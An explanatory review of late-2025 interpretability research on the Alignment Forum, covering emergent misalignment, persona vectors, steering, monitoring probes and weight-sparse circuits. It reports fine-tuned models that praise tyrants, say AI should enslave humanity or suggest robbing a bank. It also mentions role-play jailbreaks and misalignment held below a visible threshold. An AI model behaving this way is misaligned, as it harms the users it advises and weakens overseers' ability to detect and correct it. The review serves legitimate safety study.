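# Interpretability on the Alignment Forum, July to December 2025: Persona Directions, Sparse Circuits and the Case for Pragmatic Interpretability

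## The forum, the posts and the tools they rely on

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its inner workings. A training process adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o predicts text well, but it doesn't produce an explanation of how the model works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes its aim as understanding the computational mechanisms behind what networks can do. This aim matters for safety because two models may answer every test question alike and still behave differently once testing stops.

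### The forum and its posts

Much of the argument about this work takes place on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to keep very powerful AI systems in line with human values. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page, it replaced an older site, the Agent Foundations Forum, and launched under its present name on 29 October 2018. The team behind LessWrong, a larger and more general discussion site, built it and still runs it. The two sites share a codebase and database, and posts on the forum automatically appear on LessWrong too, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome and FAQ*.

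Only selected LessWrong posts appear on the forum. In *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, part of the same guide, the administrators put the membership at 50 to 100 people, who may post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the forum. Everyone else can submit work for approval or post it on LessWrong, where a member may promote it. The founders wanted posts to be published immediately, with readers' votes partly replacing peer review, so a finished experiment and a personal opinion can appear side by side in the same format.

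Many laboratory papers appear on the forum only as link posts, which summarize the work and link to an outside site. LessWrong's *Interpretability (ML & AI)*, an index of posts on the subject, shows the site's address beneath each link post. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025) is a typical example. It takes one minute to read and consists of a summary by Leo Gao of OpenAI, an abstract, and links to a blog post, a paper and code, which contain all the evidence.

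The summer's main posts reported experiments on what gives a model its character. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) investigated why training a model on one kind of bad advice makes it malicious in general. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere posted a summary of their paper on "persona vectors", internal directions that correspond to traits such as flattery. By December, the main posts were about research strategy. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering. A companion post set out research areas, and Nanda discussed the two posts the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Gao defended the older goal of complete reverse-engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*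 (2025), and Jacob Steinhardt proposed a third approach in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025).

| Date (2025) | Post | Author | Kind of post |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* | Soligo, Turner and colleagues | Research update |
| Summer | Persona vectors | Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere | Summary of a paper |
| 13 November | *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* | Leo Gao, OpenAI | Link post |
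| 1 December | *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* | Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, Google DeepMind | Strategy |
| 1 December | Companion post on research areas | Google DeepMind team | Strategy |
| 5 December | *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* | Leo Gao | Reply, as a personal opinion |
| 18 December | *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* | Jacob Steinhardt | Part link post, part reply |

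OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* dates from June 2025, just before this period, and later forum posts cite it regularly. For example, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* credits it with finding an "evil persona" unit that is strongly active in models that have become misaligned.

### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In a large model, this list contains thousands of numbers. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

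A direction is a fixed pattern in that space. Researchers often find one by subtraction: they collect activations while the model shows some trait, collect others while it does not, and take the difference between the two averages. Suppose that an activation had only two numbers, and that the average came to (3, 1) with the trait and (1, 1) without it. The direction is then

(3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0).

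Its length is 2, so the unit direction, the same arrow shrunk to length 1, is (1, 0). The projection of a new activation, (2.5, 4), is how far it extends along this direction. We calculate it by multiplying the activation and the unit direction entry by entry and adding the results, which gives 2.5 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 2.5.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off activations in this way. The two averages project to 3 and 1, so a simple probe could set its threshold halfway, at 2, and would classify the new activation as showing the trait. In practice, researchers usually train the probe on labelled examples to learn both the direction and the threshold. A good score proves that the information is present in the activation, but the model may not use it.

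Steering supplies the missing test, because it changes the activation and leaves the model to carry on from there. Subtracting the vector once gives

(2.5, 4) − (2, 0) = (0.5, 4),

and adding it would have given (4.5, 4). If the trait weakens after the subtraction and grows after the addition, the direction has a causal influence on behaviour. How much to subtract is a matter of judgement: here one full subtraction leaves the activation at 0.5, already below the average of 1 for text without the trait. The toy case is also kinder than real models in one respect. The second number stayed at 4 because the direction has no component there, whereas in a real network the directions for different concepts overlap, and pushing on one disturbs others.

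### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

The directions overlap because models seem to represent many more concepts than their activations have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. For example, two numbers can hold three concepts if the three directions point 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is present, at strength 1, the activation projects to 1 on that concept's direction and to −0.5 on each of the others, so a reader can tell which concept it is. If two are present at strength 1, the activation projects to only 0.5 on each of their directions, because each concept partly cancels the other. Superposition therefore works as long as few concepts are active at a time. It also means that a single neuron (one number in the list) rarely stands for a single thing. For this reason, Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, treated superposition as the problem to solve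 before the field could pursue its larger hopes.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the crowded directions. It is a second, separate network. Its first half turns an activation h into a long list of non-negative numbers f₁, f₂, and so on, one for each of its units, or latents. Its second half multiplies each latent's direction by its number and adds up the results to make a copy, ĥ. In the basic version, training minimises

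‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where the first term is the error of the copy and the second is a charge on every latent in use. A larger λ means fewer active latents and a worse copy. Given the three spokes above, a successful autoencoder would rewrite an activation lying along the first spoke as the first latent at strength 1 and the others at zero.

Researchers then look at the texts on which a latent is most active and, if they see a common theme, call it a feature and name it. *The Story So Far*, a popular history on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an early success, in which researchers found a combination of neurons for "God" in a model with only 512 neurons. But the name remains a human guess, and the copy is never perfect. Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 working on these networks and was disappointed with the results.

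### Circuits and ablation

Directions and latents describe what a model represents at some point in its computation, while a circuit describes the computation itself, as the set of parts and connections that carry out one behaviour. The best-known example, from 2022, is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Given a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model has to continue with "Mary". Gao points out that the circuit researchers found for this simple task contains more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The researchers did not try to explain the model's other main components, the layers that process each token on its own.

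Researchers check a circuit by ablation, which means fixing the activation of part of the model at a constant value and seeing what changes. The circuit is sufficient for a behaviour if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and the circuit's parts are necessary if the behaviour fails when they are ablated. The constant may be zero or an average. In the two-number example, zero ablation of the first number turns (2.5, 4) into (0, 4), while mean ablation, over equal amounts of text with and without the trait, turns it into (2, 4). The activation may never be zero in normal use, in which case the damage comes partly from giving the rest of the model an unusual input.

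An average over sentences from the same task still carries information about the task, such as that a name should come next, so the parts supposedly switched off continue to help. Gao and the OpenAI team instead average over the model's whole pretraining text, which Gao describes as a slightly stronger test. Even this test shows only that a circuit can produce the right answers under certain conditions. It is much harder to establish faithfulness, meaning that the circuit works the way the original model does.

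### The experiment that set off the persona work

The summer's experiments on character grew out of an accidental finding that Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. They had been studying whether models can describe behaviour picked up in training. They had fine-tuned one version of GPT-4o (trained the finished model further on a small set of new examples) to write insecure code. When they asked it whether it was aligned with human values, it answered no.

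In the full experiment, each training example showed a user asking for help with code and the assistant supplying code with a security vulnerability it did not disclose. None of the roughly 6,000 examples mentioned ethics, politics or AI. Betley and colleagues then asked the trained model questions unrelated to programming, and it sometimes praised tyrants, gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humanity. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of free-form questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. These questions were suited to bringing out the behaviour, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often it would occur in ordinary use.

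In the control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Flawed code alone therefore cannot be the cause. The two insecure datasets differ in what the assistant's answer implies about the assistant. In one it does what the user asked, and in the other it quietly harms someone who trusted it. A natural reading is that the model learned to be the sort of character who would harm a trusting user, and the persona experiments set out to find this character in the activations.

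*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, the paper that grew out of the July post, cites a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. Later work has used training data that looks even more innocent. In an interview that Qureshi recorded for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in the summer of 2026, Owain Evans, one of the original team, discussed a model trained on personal preferences, such as a favourite composer. A thorough safety audit would have found nothing to remove from this data, but the preferences were Adolf Hitler's, and after training the model began to identify as him.

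### What interpretability was for, in mid-2025

Results like these gave the field a concrete problem at a time when its members disagreed about its purpose. The older hope was to understand networks so completely that one could inspect a model for deception and trust the answer. Sceptics had long doubted this approach. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) argued that other methods would probably serve any goal of interpretability better, especially when the worry is a deceptive model. In the spring of 2025, doubts came from inside the field too. According to the LessWrong index, Google DeepMind's team posted negative results for sparse autoencoders in March. In April a link post carried "The Urgency of Interpretability" by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and a week later Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, published "Interpretability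 Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI". When Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours Podcast in July, Nanda thought the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead, though he still valued the field as one source of safety tools among several. Researchers disagreed about whether full understanding was attainable, at least soon enough to matter, and whether partial understanding would be enough, since a probe or a steering vector may work on today's models for reasons nobody knows and fail without warning on the next. Gao's group at OpenAI was still pursuing full understanding, and had begun to train models with circuits simple enough for a person to draw on a whiteboard.

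## Experiments on the directions that carry a persona

Betley and colleagues could see the change in GPT-4o only in its answers. Later researchers looked for it in the activations, beginning with a large study at OpenAI.

### OpenAI's persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, first widened the range of bad training examples. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning on wrong answers from any of these fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. The misalignment score was the share of replies to 44 open-ended prompts that another GPT-4o model judged to show malicious intent or encourage illegal or unethical acts. It was 17.7% after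 fine-tuning on insecure code and 61.5% after fine-tuning on subtly wrong health advice. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly.

To find out what fine-tuning had changed, the team used model diffing, which compares the internals of two versions of a model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, the version that has only learned to predict text. They ran the 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and recorded how much each latent's average activation rose. They ranked the latents by this rise, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the top 1,000.

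A latent's activation may rise as a side effect of misalignment without causing it, so the team steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten latents that caused the most misalignment. Subtracting these latents' directions from the misaligned models made them behave better.

Of the ten, latent #10, which had the tenth-largest rise, had the strongest effect. Adding it raised GPT-4o's misalignment score from 0 to 57%. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as wartime German airmen joking about firing on a crowd. In chat data, it responds strongly to role-play jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's safety training by telling it to play a character. The team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the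 other nine concern sarcasm, including one for long passages of satirical bad advice.

Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o learned many characters from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers amplifies those who would give such answers. This would lower the training loss, but it would also make the model behave like those characters in other ways.

The increase in latent #10's activation separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. The latent was selected partly using the models trained on obviously wrong answers, so the models trained on subtly wrong answers are a fairer test. The latent also classified those correctly. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the latent was already clearly more active, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

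The latent explains only part of what the fine-tuned models do. Steering with it produces illegal recommendations but doesn't increase factual errors, which the bad-advice models make constantly. Subtracting it removed almost all the misalignment from the model trained on insecure code but left some in the one trained on bad legal advice, as OpenAI acknowledges. No single latent reproduces any fine-tuned model's full pattern of behaviour. Wang and colleagues also had an easy case to investigate, since they knew beforehand what the misbehaviour was and could elicit it at will.

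Reversing the damage took very little data. Retraining on about 120 examples of secure code lowered the insecure-code model's score from 17.7% to 0.1%, and a similar amount of good health advice lowered it to 0.5%. The model retrained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so retraining on data from another field may mainly suppress the spread of the bad behaviour. On a wider set of tests, some behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 training steps.

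In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the opposite end of the ranking, the 1,000 latents that weakened most. Many of the useful ones concern explanations and advice. The latent that weakened most, #-1, is most active on the marker that opens each assistant turn. Restoring it brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in all the misaligned models. However, many of the latents that best restore good behaviour do little to misalign the original model when subtracted. OpenAI therefore distinguishes persona features that drive misalignment from features that protect against it, and suggests that adopting a new persona generally involves suppressing the default one.

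### How broad the misalignment is

All these results depend on a misalignment score, which varies with the questions asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues' misalignment rate was only 6% on 48 pre-registered questions, against 20% on the eight selected ones. They trained 12 open models on secure and insecure code and compared the two versions on 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned in both training runs. Where misalignment occurred, it appeared late in training, and stopping early avoided it while keeping 93% of the coding skill on average.

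However, insecure code is a weak trigger for emergent misalignment. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) found that a small Qwen model gave misaligned answers 4% of the time after training on insecure code, but 20% to 26% of the time after training on bad medical, legal or security advice. Schreiber and Goldstein's count of two models in 12 is therefore weak evidence about the effects of bad advice, and in their own medical experiments early stopping prevented the spread of misalignment in only 67% of cases.

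The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the judge. Schreiber and Goldstein's two model judges agreed only moderately (0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Gupta and colleagues in which changing the judge or threshold substantially changed the rate for identical answers. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, using 3,202 test items and two judges from different model families, and found that models with the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways.

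A low rate of misaligned answers, such as 5%, is poor evidence that a model has acquired a malicious character. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, reports that training on harmless but unusual aesthetic preferences produced 5.88% misaligned answers, slightly more than Kaczér and colleagues' insecure code did. OpenAI's scores of around 60% are much stronger evidence, especially since the team read samples of the answers by hand.

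### Anthropic's persona vectors

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a method that starts from the name of a trait, whereas OpenAI started from misbehaviour and had to work out what the responsible latents meant. Anthropic tested its method on two small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly for evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making things up).

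Given a trait and a short description, an automated pipeline writes prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it. The model answers the same questions under both. In the version that Kaczér and colleagues set out, a judge model then scores the answers and discards questions where the prompts did not have the intended effect. For each remaining question qᵢ, the pipeline averages the activations over the tokens of each answer, giving h₊(qᵢ) with the trait and h₋(qᵢ) without it. With N questions, the persona vector at that layer is

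e = (1/N) Σ h₊(qᵢ) − (1/N) Σ h₋(qᵢ).

The vector's first use is monitoring. Activations extend further along the evil vector just before the model begins an evil answer, so a developer could in principle intervene before it writes anything. Shifts along a vector during fine-tuning also correlate strongly with changes in the corresponding trait.

The researchers could predict some of these shifts before training. They computed a "projection difference", which is how much further the answers in a dataset extend along the persona vector than the model's own answers to the same prompts. A large positive value means the data would pull the model towards the trait. They tested this on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations, by training models on samples with high values, samples with low values and random samples. The samples with high values strengthened the trait most. A judge model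 had rated some of these samples harmless, including requests for romantic role-play, which scored high for sycophancy.

A surprising use is preventative steering, which adds the unwanted vector during training. Suppose an activation's projection on the evil direction is 1, but fitting the bad training answers requires a projection of 3. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply the missing 2. If the researchers supply the 2 by adding the vector, the activation already fits the data, and the weights change much less along that direction. After training, the researchers stop adding the vector, and the projection falls back to about 1.

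The alternative is to let the model learn the trait during training, then subtract the vector whenever the model runs. This also reduced the trait, but it lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, because the subtraction disturbs the model's other computations. Preventative steering lowered MMLU scores little or not at all in Anthropic's experiments.

Kaczér and colleagues independently tested preventative steering on Qwen2.5-7B. The steering cut emergent misalignment by 96.6% on average, but often also prevented the model from learning the narrow task.

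| Training data | Misaligned answers to general questions, without → with preventative steering | Bad answers in the trained field, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% → 0.1% | 51.6% → 51.3% |
| Legal advice | 25.3% → 1.0% | 22.7% → 3.9% |
| Medical advice | 19.8% → 0.2% | 51.7% → 29.7% |
| Security advice | 26.3% → 1.8% | 16.8% → 6.2% |

The right-hand column shows how far the defence interferes with what a customer is trying to teach, although a real customer wouldn't want to teach bad legal advice. The defence did no damage on harmless fine-tuning tasks, but it failed badly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Training without the evil vector raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66% to 91%, but with the vector added at the strength used above, accuracy fell to 38%. This is probably because the vector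 spoiled the attempts the model was supposed to learn from.

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a method from Casademunt and colleagues, removes unwanted directions during training instead of adding them, so the model has to fit the data without them. Schreiber and Goldstein say it reduced emergent misalignment roughly tenfold in two models. The method is laborious because it needs a sparse autoencoder for each model and a person to decide which latents to remove.

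### Control without explanation

A vector can reliably change a trait without being the model's own representation of it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests on two models and five traits, many geometrically different vectors had the same effect on behaviour. Successful steering with one vector therefore could not show that the model encodes the trait along that direction. The forum post *Persona vectors* suggests that a persona may persist over many tokens, so that its recent expression predicts what comes next, but calls the mechanism unclear.

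*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) describes traits for which the standard pipeline finds no usable vector, although a vector taken from a related fine-tuned model works. Failing to extract a vector therefore does not prove that the model lacks the trait.

### Why training finds the general solution

Persona features help to explain how training on bad medical advice could make a model malicious. Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why the model doesn't learn to give bad advice only about medicine. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, after which it gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other fields didn't confine the bad advice to medicine, because adding enough to remove the general misalignment also reduced the rate of bad medical advice to below 5%.

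What worked was a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of next-token probabilities lies from another. The training minimised

loss on bad medical advice + λ × KL(original model, fine-tuned model),

with the second term computed only on advice in other fields. A large λ makes any change in those fields expensive. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a smaller λ, some models appeared equally narrow, but scaling up the fine-tuned parameters brought the general misalignment out. They had learned it and were holding it below the level at which it showed.

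The choice of text for the penalty matters. Kaczér and colleagues computed the penalty on the bad examples themselves, which also hindered learning of the narrow task and stopped the model from learning arithmetic with swapped operators.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared how efficient the narrow and general solutions were, meaning how well each achieved low loss with a small change to the model. They tested a single steering vector and two sizes of LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that training adjusts while the original weights stay fixed. They multiplied the learned parameters by a range of factors and recorded the training loss at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one did at any size, and typically needed a smaller change to do it.

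Stability means that the solution survives disturbance. The team replaced the learned parameters x with

x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is noise at right angles to x and ε sets the amount. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. In a second test, they took narrow models, removed the KL penalty and continued training on the same medical data. The models became generally misaligned.

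Oddly, a model with a broader fault is better at giving bad medical advice than a narrow one. In the forum comments, the team tentatively suggested that a narrow model also has to recognise when a question is medical, and that its rare mistakes add a lot to its loss. The loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. If a general model always gives the "correct" bad token a probability of 0.8, its loss is 0.22. A narrow model that gives 0.9 in 95% of cases but 0.01 in the other 5% has a higher average probability, yet its average loss is 0.33. One reader objected that models recognise medical questions easily, so such mistakes should be very rare. The team had not yet measured them.

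Later work fits the main result. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the training schedule to look for other solutions and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower loss. However, Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopping results suggest that models trained on insecure code, at least, pass through a stage where their misalignment is nearly narrow before it becomes broader. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* also found that the general direction influences the model's predictions for pretraining text more than the narrow direction does. It remains unexplained why pretraining should make general misalignment such an easy concept for models to use.

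### The Assistant Axis and directions that move

Pretraining also seems to supply much of the material for the helpful character that fine-tuning displaces. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three open models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded 1,200 answers for each. They averaged the activations for each role and found that, in all three models, the direction along which the roles differed most ran from fantastical characters to roles resembling the default Assistant. They defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the roles. Adding it to base models, which have had no training as assistants, made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants.

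Models move along this axis during a conversation. In simulated chats, they stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code and drifted away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own nature. Distance from the Assistant end correlated moderately with harmful answers on the next turn (0.39 to 0.52). Distance alone is an imperfect predictor of harm, because the "angel" and "demon" personas are about equally far from the Assistant but the demon gives more harmful answers.

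Lu and colleagues countered drift with activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection on the axis falls below a threshold τ. If τ is 2, capping raises a projection of 0.5 to 2 and leaves a projection of 3 unchanged. In two of the models, this reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall scores on four tests of ability. The team chose the layers and threshold that gave the best results on these same tests, so the figure may somewhat overstate the reduction. The judge model used to identify harmful answers agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 sampled answers.

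Drift creates a problem for persona vectors. Researchers usually extract them while the model is playing the Assistant, so a monitor built on them may be least reliable when the model has stopped playing that role. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) reports that the same trait vectors changed when researchers extracted them under other personas, as did the performance of probes and steering. If a trait's direction turned by 45 degrees, for example, a probe fixed on the old direction would register only 71% of the trait's strength. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), vectors that had reliably changed a model's answers to personality questionnaires had no effect once the system prompt described a character.

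## Training a model so that its circuits can be read

The persona experiments changed models' behaviour by steering along directions, but did not explain how the models computed with them. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained new models under a constraint meant to keep their computations simple enough to read. In an ordinary, or dense, language model, each neuron connects to thousands of others. The company's announcement, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), describes an alternative with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections.

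### Keeping only the largest weights

The models share GPT-2's basic design, and most have eight layers. The team trained them on Python code generated by base versions of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Some of this code was deliberately simple and repetitive.

Each training step makes the usual small adjustment to every weight, then keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. With a limit of two weights per matrix, for example, 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 would become 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A zeroed weight can return if a later adjustment makes it large enough. The model starts dense, and the limit tightens gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. A milder limit on activations keeps about 1 in 4.

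A model with so few connections can't easily spread one concept over many neurons, as dense models do in superposition. In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao distinguishes weight sparsity from the more familiar kind, in which each feature is active only occasionally. Features that are rarely active may still interact in complicated ways, whereas zero weights guarantee that most parts of the model don't interact directly. Gao sees having to train a new model as a downside, but accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

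### Cutting out a circuit

Even a sparse model is too large to inspect all at once, so the team isolated the part responsible for each of 20 simple tasks that require choosing between two continuations. In one task, the model must close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it must track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

The layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a list of running totals, called residual channels, that each layer reads from and adds to. Gao and colleagues define a node as one neuron, one attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight joining two nodes. The smallest circuit through a neuron therefore has three nodes (a read, the neuron and a write) and two edges.

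The pruning algorithm gives each node an on/off switch and learns the settings by minimising

loss on the task + c × (number of nodes switched on),

where c sets the price of a node. A switch has no slope for the training algorithm to follow, so the algorithm borrows the slope of a smooth curve. Nodes that are off stay at their average activation over the pretraining text. For each task, the team looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 86%. They then counted its edges.

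For each combination of model and task, the team ran the pruning 256 times with different settings. A search this thorough could turn up circuits that give the right answers by luck. After pruning, the team also rescaled the circuit's output scores to improve its calibration, but was not sure this step was principled.

### Smaller circuits at a high price

The circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar pretraining loss. Ablating the few nodes in the sparse model's circuits badly damaged performance, which showed that the circuits were necessary for the tasks.

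Setting more weights to zero in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, because the same number of connections can be arranged in more ways. However, Gao and colleagues couldn't keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a limit they repeat in the abstract of the version they presented at ICML in 2026.

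Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, in both training and use, as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because graphics processors multiply matrices quickly by moving them in solid blocks, which scattered zeros break up. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits built for dense blocks perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Better software would narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues think the gap can never close.

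For this reason, Gao's aim in the forum post is to build a fully interpretable model of roughly GPT-3's ability, rather than to train frontier models this way. Researchers could learn from it what to look for in larger models.

### How a sparse model closes a string

The team analyzed three circuits by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple and spending about a day on each. The clearest result was the circuit for closing strings, which has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

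In the first layer, two neurons respond to the token that opens the string. One is a quote detector, which is positive for both single and double quotation marks. The other is a quote classifier, which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

An attention head in a later layer carries this information forward. In general, a head compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token, turns the matches into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the earlier tokens' values. Here the key comes from the quote detector, the value comes from the classifier, and the query is practically constant. Suppose that the match is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at four other tokens. The quote then receives a weight of

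e⁶ / (e⁶ + 4) ≈ 0.99,

so the head copies almost exactly the classifier's value to the end of the string. A positive value makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative value makes it close with a single one.

The two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The team hopes that a researcher could find such a circuit by following the edges, without first choosing a task. Only some nodes keep the same meaning throughout the pretraining text.

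### A circuit that predicted a failure

The bracket-counting circuit determines whether a Python list needs one closing bracket or two. It first marks every opening bracket. An attention head then averages these marks over the whole context and writes the result, a measure of nesting depth, to a residual channel. A second head applies a threshold to this measure, so that the circuit outputs two closing brackets only if the depth is high enough.

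The circuit averages over tokens instead of counting brackets, so it can misclassify a long nested list as flat. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1, every other token counts as 0, and the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket averages 0.05 and a nested list with two averages 0.10, so the circuit classifies both correctly. If the nested list still has only two opening brackets after 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05 and the circuit classifies it as flat.

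Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then found it in the whole, unpruned model, which failed to close long nested lists correctly. The errors tracked the depth channel's activation. The researchers also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

This is better evidence of faithfulness than the ablation tests, because a circuit that only happened to give the right answers on the pruning examples would probably not have predicted an unfamiliar error in the full model. However, the test mainly confirms the averaging step, and the team simplified the circuit by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and rescaling two nodes to compensate. The six channels in their account have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the components they left out have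 another 1,217. The team doubts that anyone could trace this circuit without data from the task.

The third circuit tracks a variable's type by copying the variable's name to the place where its value is set, then using the name to look up the value later. The team could only partly explain this circuit.

All three behaviours are far simpler than a persona. In the comments on Gao's post, Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to the circuitry behind a model's high-level goals, which presumably involves much more than two neurons and two attention channels. According to the paper, circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large and might need automated tools to interpret, and some behaviour may have no simple description.

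### Bridges to dense models

The sparse models would be more useful if they helped explain the dense models people use, so the team trained some sparse models together with "bridges" to an existing dense model. Before each attention or neuron layer, one half of a bridge converts the dense model's activation into a corresponding activation for the sparse model, and the other half does the reverse.

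Training rewards accurate translation of activations between the two models. It also uses hybrid runs, in which one model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge converts the activation, and the other model runs the remaining layers. The hybrid's predictions should match the dense model's.

The published tests cover two behaviours in one four-layer dense model. In the first, the researchers gave the model a string with a double quote, changed the sparse model's quote classifier to its single-quote value, and sent the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single quote. In the second, they altered a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon. This also moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less strongly.

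The researchers picked both channels by hand, and both tests are forms of steering, so the dense model may still compute its answer through a different circuit. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary. They suggest bridging a sparse model to a larger one on a narrow but important range of text, such as text involving deception, where a complete explanation would take too many resources.

### Interpretable yet unfaithful

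Gao and colleagues also acknowledged that their circuits were not fully faithful. They compared the circuits against a stricter standard from 2022, causal scrubbing. It requires that a node outside the circuit can be replaced by any value it takes on ordinary text, not just its average, and that any two values that supposedly mean the same thing can be swapped. The circuits met the swapping condition on only some tasks, and early results suggested that the replacement condition was much harder to meet than mean ablation.

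*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) reports a replication done in the Anthropic Fellows Program. Drori trained two-layer models on simple English stories and pruned them on three language tasks. The sparse versions had 0.5 to 1.3 million nonzero weights. The main result mostly held up. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

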